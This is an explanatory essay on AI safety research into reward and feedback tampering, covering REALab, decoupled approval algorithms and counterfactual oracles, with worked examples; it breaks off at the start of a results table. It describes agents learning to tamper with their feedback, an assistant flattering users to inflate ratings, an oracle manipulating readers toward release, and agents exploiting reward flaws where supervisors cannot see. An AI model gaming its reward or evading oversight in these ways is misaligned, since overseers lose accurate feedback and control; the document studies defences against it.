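A failure shows only that the design leads to tampering when the agent can reach its feedback. A designer who can keep the feedback out of reach may still be able to use the same algorithm safely.

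Success is weaker evidence, because an agent that passes may never have discovered what moving a block does, or its approver may have been trained to discourage tampering. For Seek-Avoid, a second task in which the agent gathers good objects and avoids bad ones, Uesato and colleagues trained the approver with a penalty for tampering, calculated from the true and observed rewards. Agents that followed its approval rarely tampered, whether or not their feedback was decoupled. Experimenters who know that moving blocks is the problem can train an approver to discourage it, but they could not do the same for a form of tampering they had not thought of.

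Passing is more informative if standard agents tamper in the same rooms and the approver is tampering-agnostic, meaning that it does not try to recognise or penalise tampering. Unlock Door meets both conditions. But the evidence covers only one way of corrupting feedback, in agents trained and tested in the same world.

### Where the registers stand, and what they leave out

The most awkward limit is that Kumar and colleagues had to move the registers close to the apples before agents discovered tampering. Early in training, an agent moves more or less at random, and it has to hit a block and receive a higher number before training can favour hitting blocks. Hitting a block in a 3D room takes many small movements in the right direction.

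*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), an experiment on language models, goes further by giving the model write access to the program that evaluates its answers. The paper presents this access as a way to study reward hacking during training and does not claim that production systems usually work this way. It also says that restricting the model's permissions would generally be simpler than the remedy it studies.

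The placement of the registers also affects which remedies appear to work, because a myopic agent won't cross a room to reach one. Uesato and colleagues found that their approval-based agents without decoupling tampered only when a register lay on the way to the apples. If the registers had stood in a far corner, myopia alone might have seemed to solve the problem completely. With registers near the apples, the same agents could tamper with almost no detour, so an experiment could show whether decoupling adds any protection.

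Which placement is more realistic depends on what counts as one action. Uesato and colleagues expect approval-based methods to work best with high-level actions, such as an instruction to a separate controller, because people can judge these more easily than individual movements. Since one such action may be enough to tamper, moving the register farther away does little to prevent tampering by these agents. A register beside the apples therefore represents their situation better than it represents that of an agent that chooses each small movement.

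Kumar and colleagues also point out that agents can solve the tasks without noticing the registers. In this respect, REALab is easier than the case of an assistant that has to talk to the user who rates it.

A register holds a single number, which suits rewards and approval scores but not richer feedback such as a written comment. This design may also make some methods look worse than they are. Suppose a demonstrator recommends action 3 and the base block is two marks out of place. The imitating agent reads 5 and learns the wrong action. The same displacement would add 2 to every approval score and leave the order of the actions unchanged. Uesato and colleagues found that sending feedback through registers cut the return of one imitation learning method to about half and that of another to about a quarter. They attribute this largely to how their registers work, so the result is weak evidence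 about imitation learning in general.

Finally, the blocks are part of the simulated world, but the agent's policy and learning algorithm run outside it. The agent can change the number that the algorithm receives but cannot rewrite the algorithm or edit its own parameters. Research on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act in, also covers agents that can make such changes. Kumar and colleagues discuss an earlier platform, Botworld, in which robots' programs are part of the simulated world and other robots can alter them. REALab does not allow this, but researchers can use standard methods to train neural networks in its 3D world.

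Nobody outside DeepMind appears to have published experiments on the platform. The decoupled approval experiments come from the same group. Kumar and colleagues called it "our internal platform" when they shared their drafts, and neither REALab paper announces a release. Outside researchers would therefore have to build a comparable world to test how far the results depend on the position of the blocks or on the threshold of 10.

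## Decoupled approval with policy gradients, and the corruptions it can withstand

The researcher David Lindner noted on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025) that an agent that learns myopically from approval can still have an incentive to win that approval by bad means within a single step. Decoupled approval targets this remaining incentive.

### Origins

Uesato and colleagues built on approval direction, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. An approval-directed agent takes whichever action it expects a human overseer to rate most highly after careful thought. Because the overseer rates actions and not their results, they can rate an action that the agent never carries out. In a later version of Christiano's proposal, the agent carries out most of its actions without receiving a score. With small probability, it instead sends a description of an action to a human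 to score, and it learns only from these scored actions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, arrived at a similar separation while working on a different problem, the design of oracles, which are AI systems that can only answer questions. An oracle that is rewarded after people read its answer may earn more by choosing an answer that influences them. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release the oracle from its confinement, and the oracle would value release above everything else.

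Their counterfactual oracle usually receives no reward at all. It shuts down as soon as it has answered, people then read the answer, and the reward is zero whatever the answer was. Occasionally a random "erasure event" hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If F is the quantity to predict, o is the oracle's answer, and I_E equals 1 when an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, the reward is

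R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here S is a scoring rule, such as negative squared error, that gives the highest average score for stating the expected value of F. The oracle therefore maximizes its average score by stating the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer, and it gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast is public, a company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would earn 6 without a forecast therefore earns 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. A network rewarded for accurate public forecasts would do best to forecast 10.5 for this company, because its profit would then also be 10.5. The counterfactual oracle's error fell to zero in the erased episodes but not in the public ones, because it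 had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody saw the forecast.

The design is inefficient because the oracle learns only from answers that nobody can use. It also depends on an automated judge that the oracle cannot manipulate. After an erasure, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people act on the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) later moved the erasure events into the oracle's planning model, so that they never happen in the real world.

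Decoupled approval avoids the waste by letting the agent act and learn at every step, but it gives up the complete separation between an output and its own score. An erased answer reaches nobody, so it cannot affect how anyone judges it. In decoupled approval, the action taken can still distort the feedback that arrives on the same step, and the protection comes from getting feedback about an independently chosen action.

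In the decoupled learning that Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2017, the agent receives reports about randomly chosen states. Uesato and colleagues instead keep the query in the agent's current state and vary only the action. They do this for efficiency, because the feedback then concerns situations the agent encounters.

They also describe a simpler scheme, "human-in-the-loop approval", to give an intuition for the method. The agent proposes an action in words, a supervisor scores the proposal, and only then does the agent act. Even if the action tampers with the feedback, the agent has already received an intact score for it. This would work, but the agent would have to stop and wait for a person at every step. With decoupled approval, the supervisor can score queries later.

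### The algorithm

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters θ directly. The quantity they rely on is the score function, ∇ log π(k | s), which gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make action k more likely in state s. The algorithm multiplies this direction by the feedback for k, so that high feedback produces a large step towards k. (The word "score" in its name has nothing to do with the approver's scores.)

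Decoupled approval policy gradients, or DA-PG, start with all parameters at zero and repeat the following steps.

1. The agent observes the current state s.
2. It samples a taken action a and a query action k from the same policy π(· | s), independently of each other.
3. It carries out a, and the world moves to a new state s′ drawn from f(s, a). The approver scores k, which gives the true approval δ(s, k).
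4. The agent receives the observed approval d̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), which the new state may have corrupted.
5. It updates its parameters to θ + α d̃ ∇ log π(k | s), where α is the learning rate.

If the agent samples one action in the second step and uses it for both purposes, the algorithm becomes ordinary policy-gradient learning from approval.

### Why the corruption cancels

Uesato and colleagues prove their main result for additive query-independent corruption, which adds a fixed amount c_s′ to the feedback in each state s′, whatever the query was. They show that under this corruption, DA-PG has the same expected update as ordinary approval training without corruption.

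The observed approval is δ(s, k) + c_s′, so the expected update, leaving out the learning rate, splits into two terms:

E[d̃ ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c_s′ ∇ log π(k | s)]

The proof consists of showing that the second term is zero, and it uses two facts.

The first is *independent sampling*. The corruption c_s′ depends on the new state, which depends on the taken action a. The score function depends on the query k. Since the agent samples a and k independently, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations:

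E[c_s′ ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[c_s′] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The other fact is that *the score function has mean zero*. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so averaging it over the policy's own choices gives

E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) × ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇ 1 = 0

where the sums run over all actions k. Probabilities always add up to 1, so no change of parameters can make every action more likely at once.

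Only the first term is left. It equals the update of an ordinary agent with uncorrupted approval, because k comes from the same policy that an ordinary agent would use to choose its action. In ordinary approval training, k and a are the same action, so the corruption depends on the query and the factorisation fails.

The cancellation holds even when the agent queries some actions more often than others. If an agent has two actions and chooses one of them 90% of the time, it will query that action nine times as often as the other, but each of those queries will change the policy only a ninth as much. An equal bonus on every query therefore pushes the policy equally toward both actions.

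The independence holds for a given policy, but it can fail over the whole of training because the same changing policy produces both actions. The Q-learning version of decoupled approval therefore needs a correction.

Aligned update incentives require that the average update never lowers expected true approval. Showing that corruption leaves the expected update unchanged doesn't quite establish this, because a large step along the gradient can overshoot and lower approval. Uesato and colleagues therefore prove the stronger property for a special case, a policy that mixes two fixed expert policies in adjustable proportions. In that case, expected approval rises steadily as the better expert's share grows, so a step toward that expert can't overshoot. For neural networks in general, they claim only that the expected update is the same as it would be without corruption.

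### A two-action example

In an appendix to the paper, Uesato and colleagues ran their algorithms on a small test problem in which approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and taking the tampering action adds 10 to whatever approval the agent observes. The expected updates given here are derived from their algorithm but do not appear in the paper.

Let the policy have a single parameter, the logit θ, which sets the probability of tampering to p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). A positive update to θ makes tampering more likely. The score function is 1 − p when the agent tampers and −p when it works. At the start both actions have probability 0.5, so the score function is +0.5 for tampering and −0.5 for working.

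An ordinary approval learner observes an approval of 10 when it tampers, which gives an update of 10 × 0.5 = +5. It observes an approval of 1 when it works, which gives an update of 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. The average update is +2.25, so training favours tampering, even though the approver prefers that the learner work.

A decoupled learner has four equally likely outcomes.

| Taken action | Query action | Observed approval | Update to the tampering logit |
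|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | +5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | −5.5 |
| Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 |

The average is −0.25, which favours working. Without corruption, the updates would be 0 for a query about tampering and −0.5 for a query about working, which also average −0.25.

Individual updates vary widely around this reassuring average. When the agent tampers, the feedback pushes the policy hard in one direction or the other, depending on which action the agent happened to query. The standard deviation of the four updates is about 3.7, nearly fifteen times the size of the average. The agent needs about 220 steps before the typical error in its measured average update is as small as the true average, compared with a single step without corruption.

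Practitioners usually reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the average feedback, from every observation. This leaves the expected update unchanged, for the same reason that the corruption cancels. In the example, a baseline of 5.5 lowers the standard deviation to 2.5, so about 100 steps are enough. A baseline that depends only on the state can't remove the remaining noise, which comes from whether the agent tampered on that step.

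A policy that already tampers most of the time learns even more slowly. At p = 0.9 the expected update shrinks to −0.09, and without a baseline the agent needs roughly 1,200 steps to reach the same precision. Decoupling removes the bias towards tampering, but a policy that tampers often at the start may take a long time to stop.

Uesato and colleagues' results on this problem are consistent with that account. They stored the policy as a small table of values instead of a neural network, added a bonus that encourages random exploration, and ran each algorithm 100 times from random starting values. DA-PG favoured working more than 80% of the time in 95 of its runs, while ordinary approval training did so in none. They attribute DA-PG's five failures to starting values so unfavourable that the agent never explored enough to learn.

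The query must also be allowed to coincide with the taken action, as it does in half of the cases above. If the agent always asked about a different action, the two actions would be dependent again, and it would query working whenever it tampered. With p = 0.5, the expected update would be −2.75 if tampering added 10 to the approval, but +2.25, towards tampering, if it subtracted 10. With independent sampling, the expected update is −0.25 in both cases.

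Uesato and colleagues also tested the method on 1,000 problems with ten states and four actions each. They drew rewards, transitions and corruption at random, and scaled the corruption to be larger than the rewards. The approver was an agent that had learned each problem without corruption. They counted a learner as successful if it earned more than 80% of the approver's true return. DA-PG succeeded in all 1,000 problems and ordinary approval training in 35% of them. On average, the ordinary learner received higher observed approval than DA-PG but lower true approval, as expected of an agent that pursues corrupted feedback.

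The 35% shows that corruption larger than the rewards doesn't always mislead an ordinary learner, presumably because the available actions sometimes lead to similar amounts of corruption. The 100% is good evidence that the expected-update result holds in actual training runs despite the noise. But these tests stay close to the theorem's conditions, and Uesato and colleagues believe that the assumption of additive query-independent corruption is too strong for many real settings and say that even REALab violates it.

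### Self-aggrandizing actions

The violation they worry about most directly is a "self-aggrandizing action", which raises the observed feedback specifically for queries about that same action. For example, an assistant might flatter its user in a way that convinces the user flattery is kind. The user would then give flattery higher scores but score honest answers the same as before.

Uesato and colleagues discuss this case only in words, and the calculations in the rest of this part are not theirs. These calculations keep DA-PG's update rule and the two-action example, and change only how tampering affects the observed approval.

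Suppose tampering adds 10 only to queries about tampering. The bonus then arrives only if the agent both takes and queries the tampering action, which happens with probability p². The expected update is

−p(1 − p) + 10p²(1 − p) = p(1 − p)(10p − 1)

The first term is the true preference for working, and the second is the corruption, which no longer cancels. The sum is negative when p is below 0.1 and positive above that. At p = 0.5 it is +1, so an agent that starts with no preference between the actions learns to tamper. If the agent starts with a 5% chance of tampering, the updates push it, on average, towards working.

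Ordinary approval training has an expected update of 9p(1 − p) in this case, which favours tampering at every value of p. Decoupling still helps, because the agent has to tamper and ask about tampering on the same step, which happens very rarely when tampering is a rare action.

This agrees with Uesato and colleagues' conjecture that a guarantee might hold under much weaker assumptions, as long as the probability of selecting self-aggrandizing actions is small enough at each step. They suspect this is why the method could work in environments such as REALab, but leave the proof to later work.

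The example also shows how strict the "small enough" condition can be. The threshold is the difference in true approval between the two actions divided by the size of the bonus, here 1/10. An agent that chooses among ten equally likely high-level actions, one of which is self-aggrandizing with a bonus of 10, starts exactly at the threshold. A bonus of 1,000 would lower the threshold to 1/1,000. A designer who doesn't know what forms of tampering are possible can't know the size of the bonus, so can't tell whether the starting policy is on the safe side of the threshold.

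A policy that starts below the threshold can still cross it by chance. With a learning rate of 0.1 and p = 0.05, the agent has a one in 400 chance on any step of both taking and querying the tampering action. One such step raises p to about 0.12, where the expected update favours tampering. A smaller learning rate makes such a step less likely to matter, because no single step can move the policy far. This risk is a reason to read the conjecture as Uesato and colleagues phrase it, as a claim that the incentives stay aligned with high probability.

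### Overwritten and reversed feedback

Other corruptions depend on the true approval without favouring any particular query. A general formula covers several of them. Suppose that taking action a turns every approval score δ into

m_a × δ + b_a

whichever action the agent queried. The shift b_a cancels for the same reason as before. What remains is the uncorrupted update multiplied by the average of m_a over the actions the policy takes. The additive corruption in the theorem is the case in which m_a is always 1.

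If tampering overwrites the feedback with a constant, m_a is 0 for tampering and 1 for working. The average is 1 − p, and the expected update is −p(1 − p)². This favours working at every value of p, whatever the constant is, but learning is slower. The update is half its uncorrupted size at p = 0.5 and a tenth at p = 0.9.

Uesato and colleagues use a more extreme case to show why some assumption is necessary. They consider a corruption function that always overwrites the feedback with a constant, so the learner receives no information about approval. In the formula, m_a is then 0 for every action, so the expected update is zero and the agent can't learn. An agent that tampers on only some steps can still learn from the others.

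If tampering reverses the sign of the feedback, m_a is −1 for tampering and 1 for working. Its average is 1 − 2p, so the expected update is p(1 − p)(2p − 1). This favours tampering once p exceeds 0.5, because more than half of the feedback is then reversed.

Ordinary approval training does better here, favouring working at every p, but only because the approver happened to score tampering as 0. Reversing the sign of 0 changes nothing, so the learner observes 0 for tampering and 1 for working. Approval scores need only rank the actions, so the approver could equally well have given 0 for working and −1 for tampering. The ordinary learner would then observe +1 for tampering and 0 for working, and would learn to tamper. The decoupled threshold of 0.5 is the same on either scale.

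Decoupling also cannot help when the description of an action sways the person scoring it, whether or not the agent takes that action. If asking about tampering raises its score by 10 regardless of which action the agent takes, the expected decoupled update is 9p(1 − p), the same as in ordinary training. In the paper's terms, this violates the assumption that the approver gives accurate approval.

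The expected updates for the two-action example are as follows.

| Effect on observed approval | Ordinary approval training | Decoupled approval | Decoupled training favours tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering adds 10 to every query | 9p(1 − p) | −p(1 − p) | Never |
| Tampering adds 10 to queries about tampering | 9p(1 − p) | p(1 − p)(10p − 1) | If p > 0.1 |
| Tampering overwrites the score with 10 | 9p(1 − p) | −p(1 − p)² | Never |
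| Tampering reverses the sign of the score | −p(1 − p) | p(1 − p)(2p − 1) | If p > 0.5 |
| Asking about tampering adds 10 | 9p(1 − p) | 9p(1 − p) | Always |

Decoupling therefore protects against somewhat more than the theorem covers. In a single state, the expected update has the right direction under any corruption that affects all queries in the same way and, on average, preserves a positive fraction of the true approval. But a neural network shares parameters across states, so if overwriting shrinks the updates in some states more than in others, the network will give those states less weight than the approver intended.

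### Shah's assessment, and what the approver has to supply

Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, reviewed decoupled approval in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research. The idea behind current-reward-function optimisation is to judge a plan before tampering can affect the judgement, and Shah presented decoupled approval as a way to bring that idea into deep reinforcement learning. In his example, an assistant's software writes users' satisfaction ratings to a file and trains on them, which gives an ordinary learner an incentive to rewrite the file. The assistant could ask the user beforehand whether rewriting the file is a good idea, but it can't ask about every action, and it has to take some actions to explore.

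Shah liked the overseer's role in the method. Information about what counts as tampering has to come from somewhere, and he thought a human overseer was the natural source. He also thought the overseer has to do fairly little. When the assistant proposes to rewrite the file, the overseer only has to notice that this doesn't help anyone. The overseer doesn't have to recognise that the rewrite would corrupt the ratings, or to penalise the proposal for that reason.

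That is right when tampering takes the place of useful work, as in the two-action example, but it is less comforting when an agent can do both at once. Suppose the assistant can answer a question, or answer it equally well and also rewrite the file. An overseer who ignores the file will approve of both actions equally. The expected decoupled update is then zero, so training pushes the agent neither towards tampering nor away from it, and noise in the updates determines which habit it acquires. Decoupling is still an improvement, because ordinary approval training would push the agent towards rewriting the file. Uesato and colleagues accept this limit. When the approver is agnostic about tampering, they expect agents not to pursue corruption, but do not expect them to actively avoid it.

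Decoupled approval also makes the supervisor's job harder because the supervisor often has to score an action that the agent did not take, and so has to imagine its consequences. A supervisor who scores the action the agent has just taken can see what happened next. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and point to research on helping supervisors, such as letting the trained agent assist them or having AI systems debate in front of them.

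Shah's main reservation was about tampering that can't be undone. In the experiments, the world resets after each episode and any damage to the feedback disappears, but in many realistic cases the damage would remain. He thought decoupling was probably enough if each act of tampering does little harm and only many of them together are serious, because the agent will sometimes tamper while exploring but the algorithm won't reinforce it. If a single act is already unacceptable, such as rewriting the source code of the reward function, it doesn't help that the agent would learn not to repeat it. Shah mentioned delegative reinforcement learning, a separate line of work, which avoids relying on resets for this reason.

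A permanent shift of every score by the same amount does no lasting harm to a decoupled learner, because the shift cancels at every step. Under the formula for overwritten feedback, however, a permanent overwrite reduces every later expected update to zero, so the policy stops improving. An agent with a 1% chance per step of making such an overwrite has a 63% chance of doing so at least once within 100 steps.

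The forum discussion added little to this, because the substantive comment on Kumar and colleagues' LessWrong drafts was about REALab, not the algorithm.

Shah connected the problem of the first act of tampering to how current systems learn. Deep reinforcement learning relies mainly on experience, so removing the incentive to tamper helps only after the agent has tried tampering at random. He suggested that a much more capable system would also reason about its actions, and that removing the incentive might then keep it from ever tampering. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it concerns only the average update on queries the agent has actually made.

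## Decoupled approval with Q-learning: tampering without a causal path

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Q-learning instead learns a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state and derives its policy from those values. In ordinary Q-learning the value estimates all the reward that will follow the action. With approval in place of reward and a discount factor of zero, it estimates only the approval for that action. The usual policy is *ε-greedy*: the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest value. After observing feedback d, it moves the value part of the way towards d:

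Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α d

A learning rate α of 0.1 closes a tenth of the gap.

The Q-values remain in use after the policy that produced them has changed, which causes a problem for decoupling that policy gradients don't have. Uesato and colleagues' decoupled version, DA-QL, solves it with an *importance-sampling correction*, which gives more weight to queries that the agent rarely makes.

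1. In state s, the agent samples a taken action a and a query action k independently, using ε-greedy policies based on the same values.
2. It carries out a and receives the approval for k, which the new state may have corrupted.
3. It sets the learning rate to α = α₀ / (M(s) × π(k | s)), where α₀ is a constant, M(s) is the number of visits to s so far, and π(k | s) is the probability of the query.
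4. It updates Q(s, k), and no other value.

Suppose the agent queries one action 95% of the time and another 5% of the time. It updates the first action's value 19 times as often, but each update to the second action's value is 19 times as strong. On average, both values move the same fraction of the way toward their targets per visit.

Dividing by a very small probability could push the learning rate above 1 and make the value estimate overshoot. Uesato and colleagues therefore let random exploration decay for the actions the agent takes but keep a minimum amount for queries.

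### What the correction guarantees

Under additive query-independent corruption, the expected change in a value on one visit is

β × (δ(s, k) + E[c] − Q(s, k))

where β = α₀ / M(s), δ is the true approval, and E[c] is the average corruption under the current policy. Neither β nor E[c] depends on the query. When one subtracts the expected change for one action from that for another, E[c] disappears. The difference between the two values therefore moves, on average, towards the difference in true approval, however much the agent is tampering at the time.

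Uesato and colleagues adapt a 1993 convergence proof for ordinary Q-learning to show that, for any two actions k and k′,

Q(s, k) − Q(s, k′) → δ(s, k) − δ(s, k′)

with probability one. The values themselves may stay inflated. If the true approvals are 1 and 0, learned values of 11 and 10 serve just as well, because the agent acts only on their order. DA-QL therefore has aligned convergence incentives, which the policy-gradient version lacks in general. The proof covers only agents that store a separate value for every state and action, however, and not neural networks.

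### How the uncorrected agent learns to tamper

Uesato and colleagues then removed the division by the query's probability and ran the agent on the two-action problem. In this problem, working earns an approval of 1 and tampering earns 0, but taking the tampering action adds 10 to the observed score. The agent's learned value for tampering was higher than its learned value for working on almost every step.

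This is surprising because the query still can't affect the corruption. Under any fixed policy, queries about working receive 1 point more on average than queries about tampering. But the policy changes during training, and it determines both what the agent does and what it asks about. The more the policy favours tampering, the higher the feedback is and the more often the agent asks about tampering. The policy is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things correlate although neither affects the other.

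A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how this keeps the agent tampering. It uses a single state, a constant learning rate of 0.1 and an ε of 0.1, so the agent picks its favoured action 95% of the time. Both action values start at 5, as in the paper's plots, except that the value for tampering is very slightly higher.

1. The agent tampers on 95% of steps, which adds 9.5 to the average score. The value of tampering climbs quickly towards 9.5 because nearly every query is about it.
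2. The value of working is heading for 10.5, but the agent asks about working only once in 20 steps. It needs about 16 such queries, or more than 300 steps, to catch up.
3. The value of working reaches, say, 9.6, and the policy switches. On the next step the agent most likely works and asks about working, and it observes an approval of 1. The value of working drops to about 8.7.
4. The value of tampering has not moved, because the agent didn't ask about it. Tampering is ahead again, so the policy switches back.
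5. The value of working needs another five or six queries, or more than 100 steps, to recover. Then it drops again.

Uesato and colleagues' plots also show the value of working rising steadily until it overtakes the value of tampering, then falling suddenly. The agent abandons working as soon as it tries it, because it compares the accurate score it now receives with an inflated one from when it was tampering.

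The average observed approvals in the simplified example are:

| | While the policy favours tampering | While the policy favours working | Over a full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries about tampering | 9.5 | 0.5 | About 9.5 |
| Queries about working | 10.5 | 1.5 | About 9.1 |

Working scores higher than tampering under both policies but lower overall, an example of Simpson's paradox. This happens because roughly one in six queries about working, but almost no queries about tampering, fall in the brief period when the agent is working and scores are low.

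With the correction, each change of policy affects the values of working and tampering equally, on average. When the agent starts working and the inflated scores stop, both values fall together, so tampering doesn't become the higher-valued action again. The correction also adds noise, since a single rare query can change a value a lot. Policy gradients don't need this correction because the score function already divides by the probability of the query.

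Uneven updating also affects Q-learning outside the study of tampering. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) attributes differences between the behavior of several independent Q-learners and earlier mathematical models of them to agents updating the values of frequently chosen actions more often. The paper changes the model to match the algorithm, whereas the importance-sampling correction changes the algorithm so that a simpler analysis holds.

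*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) studied another way a policy can create misleading correlations. In one of its gridworlds, an agent picks up a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. On its usual route, the agent always has the key when it reaches the door, so it can learn to ignore whether it has the key and then fail when it starts next to the door without one. Agents that learned from raw action values failed this way, while agents that learned from *advantages*, which are action values minus the average value for the situation, did well. Suau's explanation is that advantages give less weight to combinations that the policy makes common. He draws no conclusions about more complex tasks because all three of his environments were designed to expose the problem.

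### Results on small problems

Uesato and colleagues used the same 100-run test for the Q-learning algorithms as for the policy-gradient ones, drawing the initial values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent favoured working on more than 80% of steps.

| | Ordinary approval | Decoupled, without correction | Decoupled |
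|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0% | 15% | 98% |
| Policy gradients | 0% | Not applicable | 95% |

All the agents in this comparison are myopic and learn from the same approval scores, so the effects of the remedy's parts are easy to separate. Myopia alone doesn't help here, as expected when tampering is rewarded immediately. Decoupling without the correction helps only occasionally. In the two runs where corrected DA-QL missed the 80% mark, it still favoured working in more than half of the steps, which is consistent with a theorem about the limit of training.

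Each run settled on either working or tampering, depending on the starting values, so the 15% does not mean that the uncorrected agent tampered a little less in every run. When Uesato and colleagues started the value of working at 0 and tampering at −1, the uncorrected agent frequently learned to work, while ordinary approval Q-learning went straight to tampering. If tampering is unlikely at first, a decoupled agent rarely tampers on the same step that it asks about tampering, so it seldom credits tampering with an inflated score. Uesato and colleagues conclude that imperfect decoupling may still be valuable in practice, especially if other safeguards make tampering unlikely at the start of training.

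Uesato and colleagues ran only the policy-gradient algorithms on their 1,000 randomly generated problems, so the tabular evidence for DA-QL's correction comes from a single two-action problem. They also tested a neural-network agent without the correction in REALab.

### Algorithms and objectives

The corrected and uncorrected agents share an environment and an approver but learn opposite behavior. Uesato and colleagues use the pair to illustrate why they derive incentives from how an algorithm updates the policy, not just from its feedback. They point out that many deep reinforcement learning systems have components that make incentives harder to derive, such as several loss functions or optimizers that work on different timescales.

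Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had found a similar effect with a different incentive. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point, so an agent with a discount factor of zero should always defect. Yet Q-learning agents with that discount factor cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. An ε-greedy agent usually repeats its last action, so cooperation tends to follow cooperation, and the agent attributes the previous action's reward to the current one.

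The effect is fragile, because the agent always learned to defect unless Krueger and colleagues gave it one artificial memory and a particular starting state. The result still matters for decoupled approval, which relies on a discount factor of zero to remove the incentive to set up later tampering. Krueger and colleagues prevented the failure by moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that an agent no longer received the benefits of its own previous action.

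The researchers also trained policy-gradient agents, which defected as intended. When they added an outer training loop that periodically replaced the worst agents with copies of the best, many agents learned to cooperate, even though the rewards and discount factor stayed the same.

The differences between algorithms can be even larger. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested four algorithms on a task that the agent can do in simulation or in reality, either honestly or by exploiting a flaw in the reward. The reward is higher in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor stops the real agent, which receives a 3-point penalty.

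Agents trained with Q-learning or one version of Sarsa, a related algorithm, chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw in both settings and were caught. Agents trained with another version of Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervened, and exploited the flaw there. An evolutionary method, which adjusts whole policies according to their total reward, produced agents that were honest in simulation but exploited the flaw in reality. Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 runs. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents that were caught arguably preferable, even though they earned less reward, because their behavior makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

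These results complicate a common method of analysing tampering. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues draw *causal influence diagrams*, graphs in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark the agent's decisions and rewards. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from a decision through that thing to a reward. Such a path makes the goal possible but not certain. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a graphical criterion for this kind of incentive is sound and complete.

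A diagram of decoupled approval that treats the query as the decision has no arrow from the query to the corruption. It therefore rules out a tampering incentive, yet the uncorrected agent learns to tamper. If the diagram instead treats the whole policy as the decision, it allows for tampering, because the policy influences the taken action, which influences the corruption. But this second diagram also describes the corrected agent, which has no incentive to tamper. The two agents differ only in the size of their updates, which neither diagram represents.

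This doesn't contradict the graphical results, which concern agents that choose the best decision for the objective in the diagram. The uncorrected agent doesn't do that. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) had already accepted that different algorithms and training methods can need different diagrams. Langlois and Everitt state more explicitly that their diagrams show the causal structure an algorithm optimises, which may differ from the structure of the world. For one of their Sarsa variants, they could not draw a complete diagram with a single decision, because the algorithm's objective is not a well-defined optimisation problem.

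A designer who relies on a diagram therefore also has to show that the algorithm optimises what the diagram depicts. Uesato and colleagues see the two kinds of analysis as complementary, since a designer can use diagrams to find designs and study the updates to check the assumptions behind them. For DA-QL, they made that check only for tables of values. In a neural network, an update to one value also shifts others, so dividing by the query's probability may no longer balance the updates exactly.

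## What trained agents did in REALab

The convergence proof for decoupled approval covers only agents that store a separate value for every state and action. Uesato and colleagues used REALab to test whether the method also works for neural networks that learn from images of a 3D world. In their main task, Unlock Door, the agent gathers small apples before unlocking a room with a large one. Two movable blocks hold the agent's feedback.

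### Agents and training

The agents use two existing learning systems, R2D2 and PPO. R2D2 is a form of Q-learning for neural networks. It has a memory of earlier observations and learns from stored experience that many copies of the agent collect in parallel. PPO is a policy-gradient method that limits how far each round of updates can change the policy. All the agents in the main comparison share one network architecture, except that the PPO agents have an extra layer that predicts the average feedback in each situation. Using this prediction as a baseline makes the updates less noisy.

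The theory fits PPO slightly less well than plain policy gradients, because PPO's limit makes the cancellation approximate rather than exact. With the setting Uesato and colleagues used, PPO ignores further changes once an action has become about 20% more or less probable than it was when the agent collected its data. Whether this limit affects an update depends partly on whether the feedback was high or low, which corruption can change.

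Decoupling either system takes little reprogramming because the agent only has to sample a separate query action and send it to the approver through a second register.

The approver was the value network of a non-embedded agent, which had learned the task from true rewards that it could not alter. For a query k in state s, the approval was

δ(s, k) = Q(s, k) − (the average of Q(s, k′) over all actions k′)

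An action therefore has positive approval if it is better than the average of the available actions. Suppose the network values three movements at 14.0, 13.9 and 13.5. Their average is 13.8, so their approvals are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3. Differences between single movements are usually small, because the agent can correct a wrong turn on the next step. A block that is 12 marks out of place adds 12 to the score, far more than the difference of 0.5 between the best and worst movements here.

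Most agents trained for eight hours, or roughly 100 million steps, although many stopped improving well before that. The standard agents, which learned from true rewards delivered through a register, trained for 24 hours. Uesato and colleagues then froze each policy and measured it over 5,000 episodes. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback differed by more than 10 at any point. Most figures are averages of two training runs with different random seeds.

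### Tampering and return in Unlock Door

| Agent | What it learned from | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
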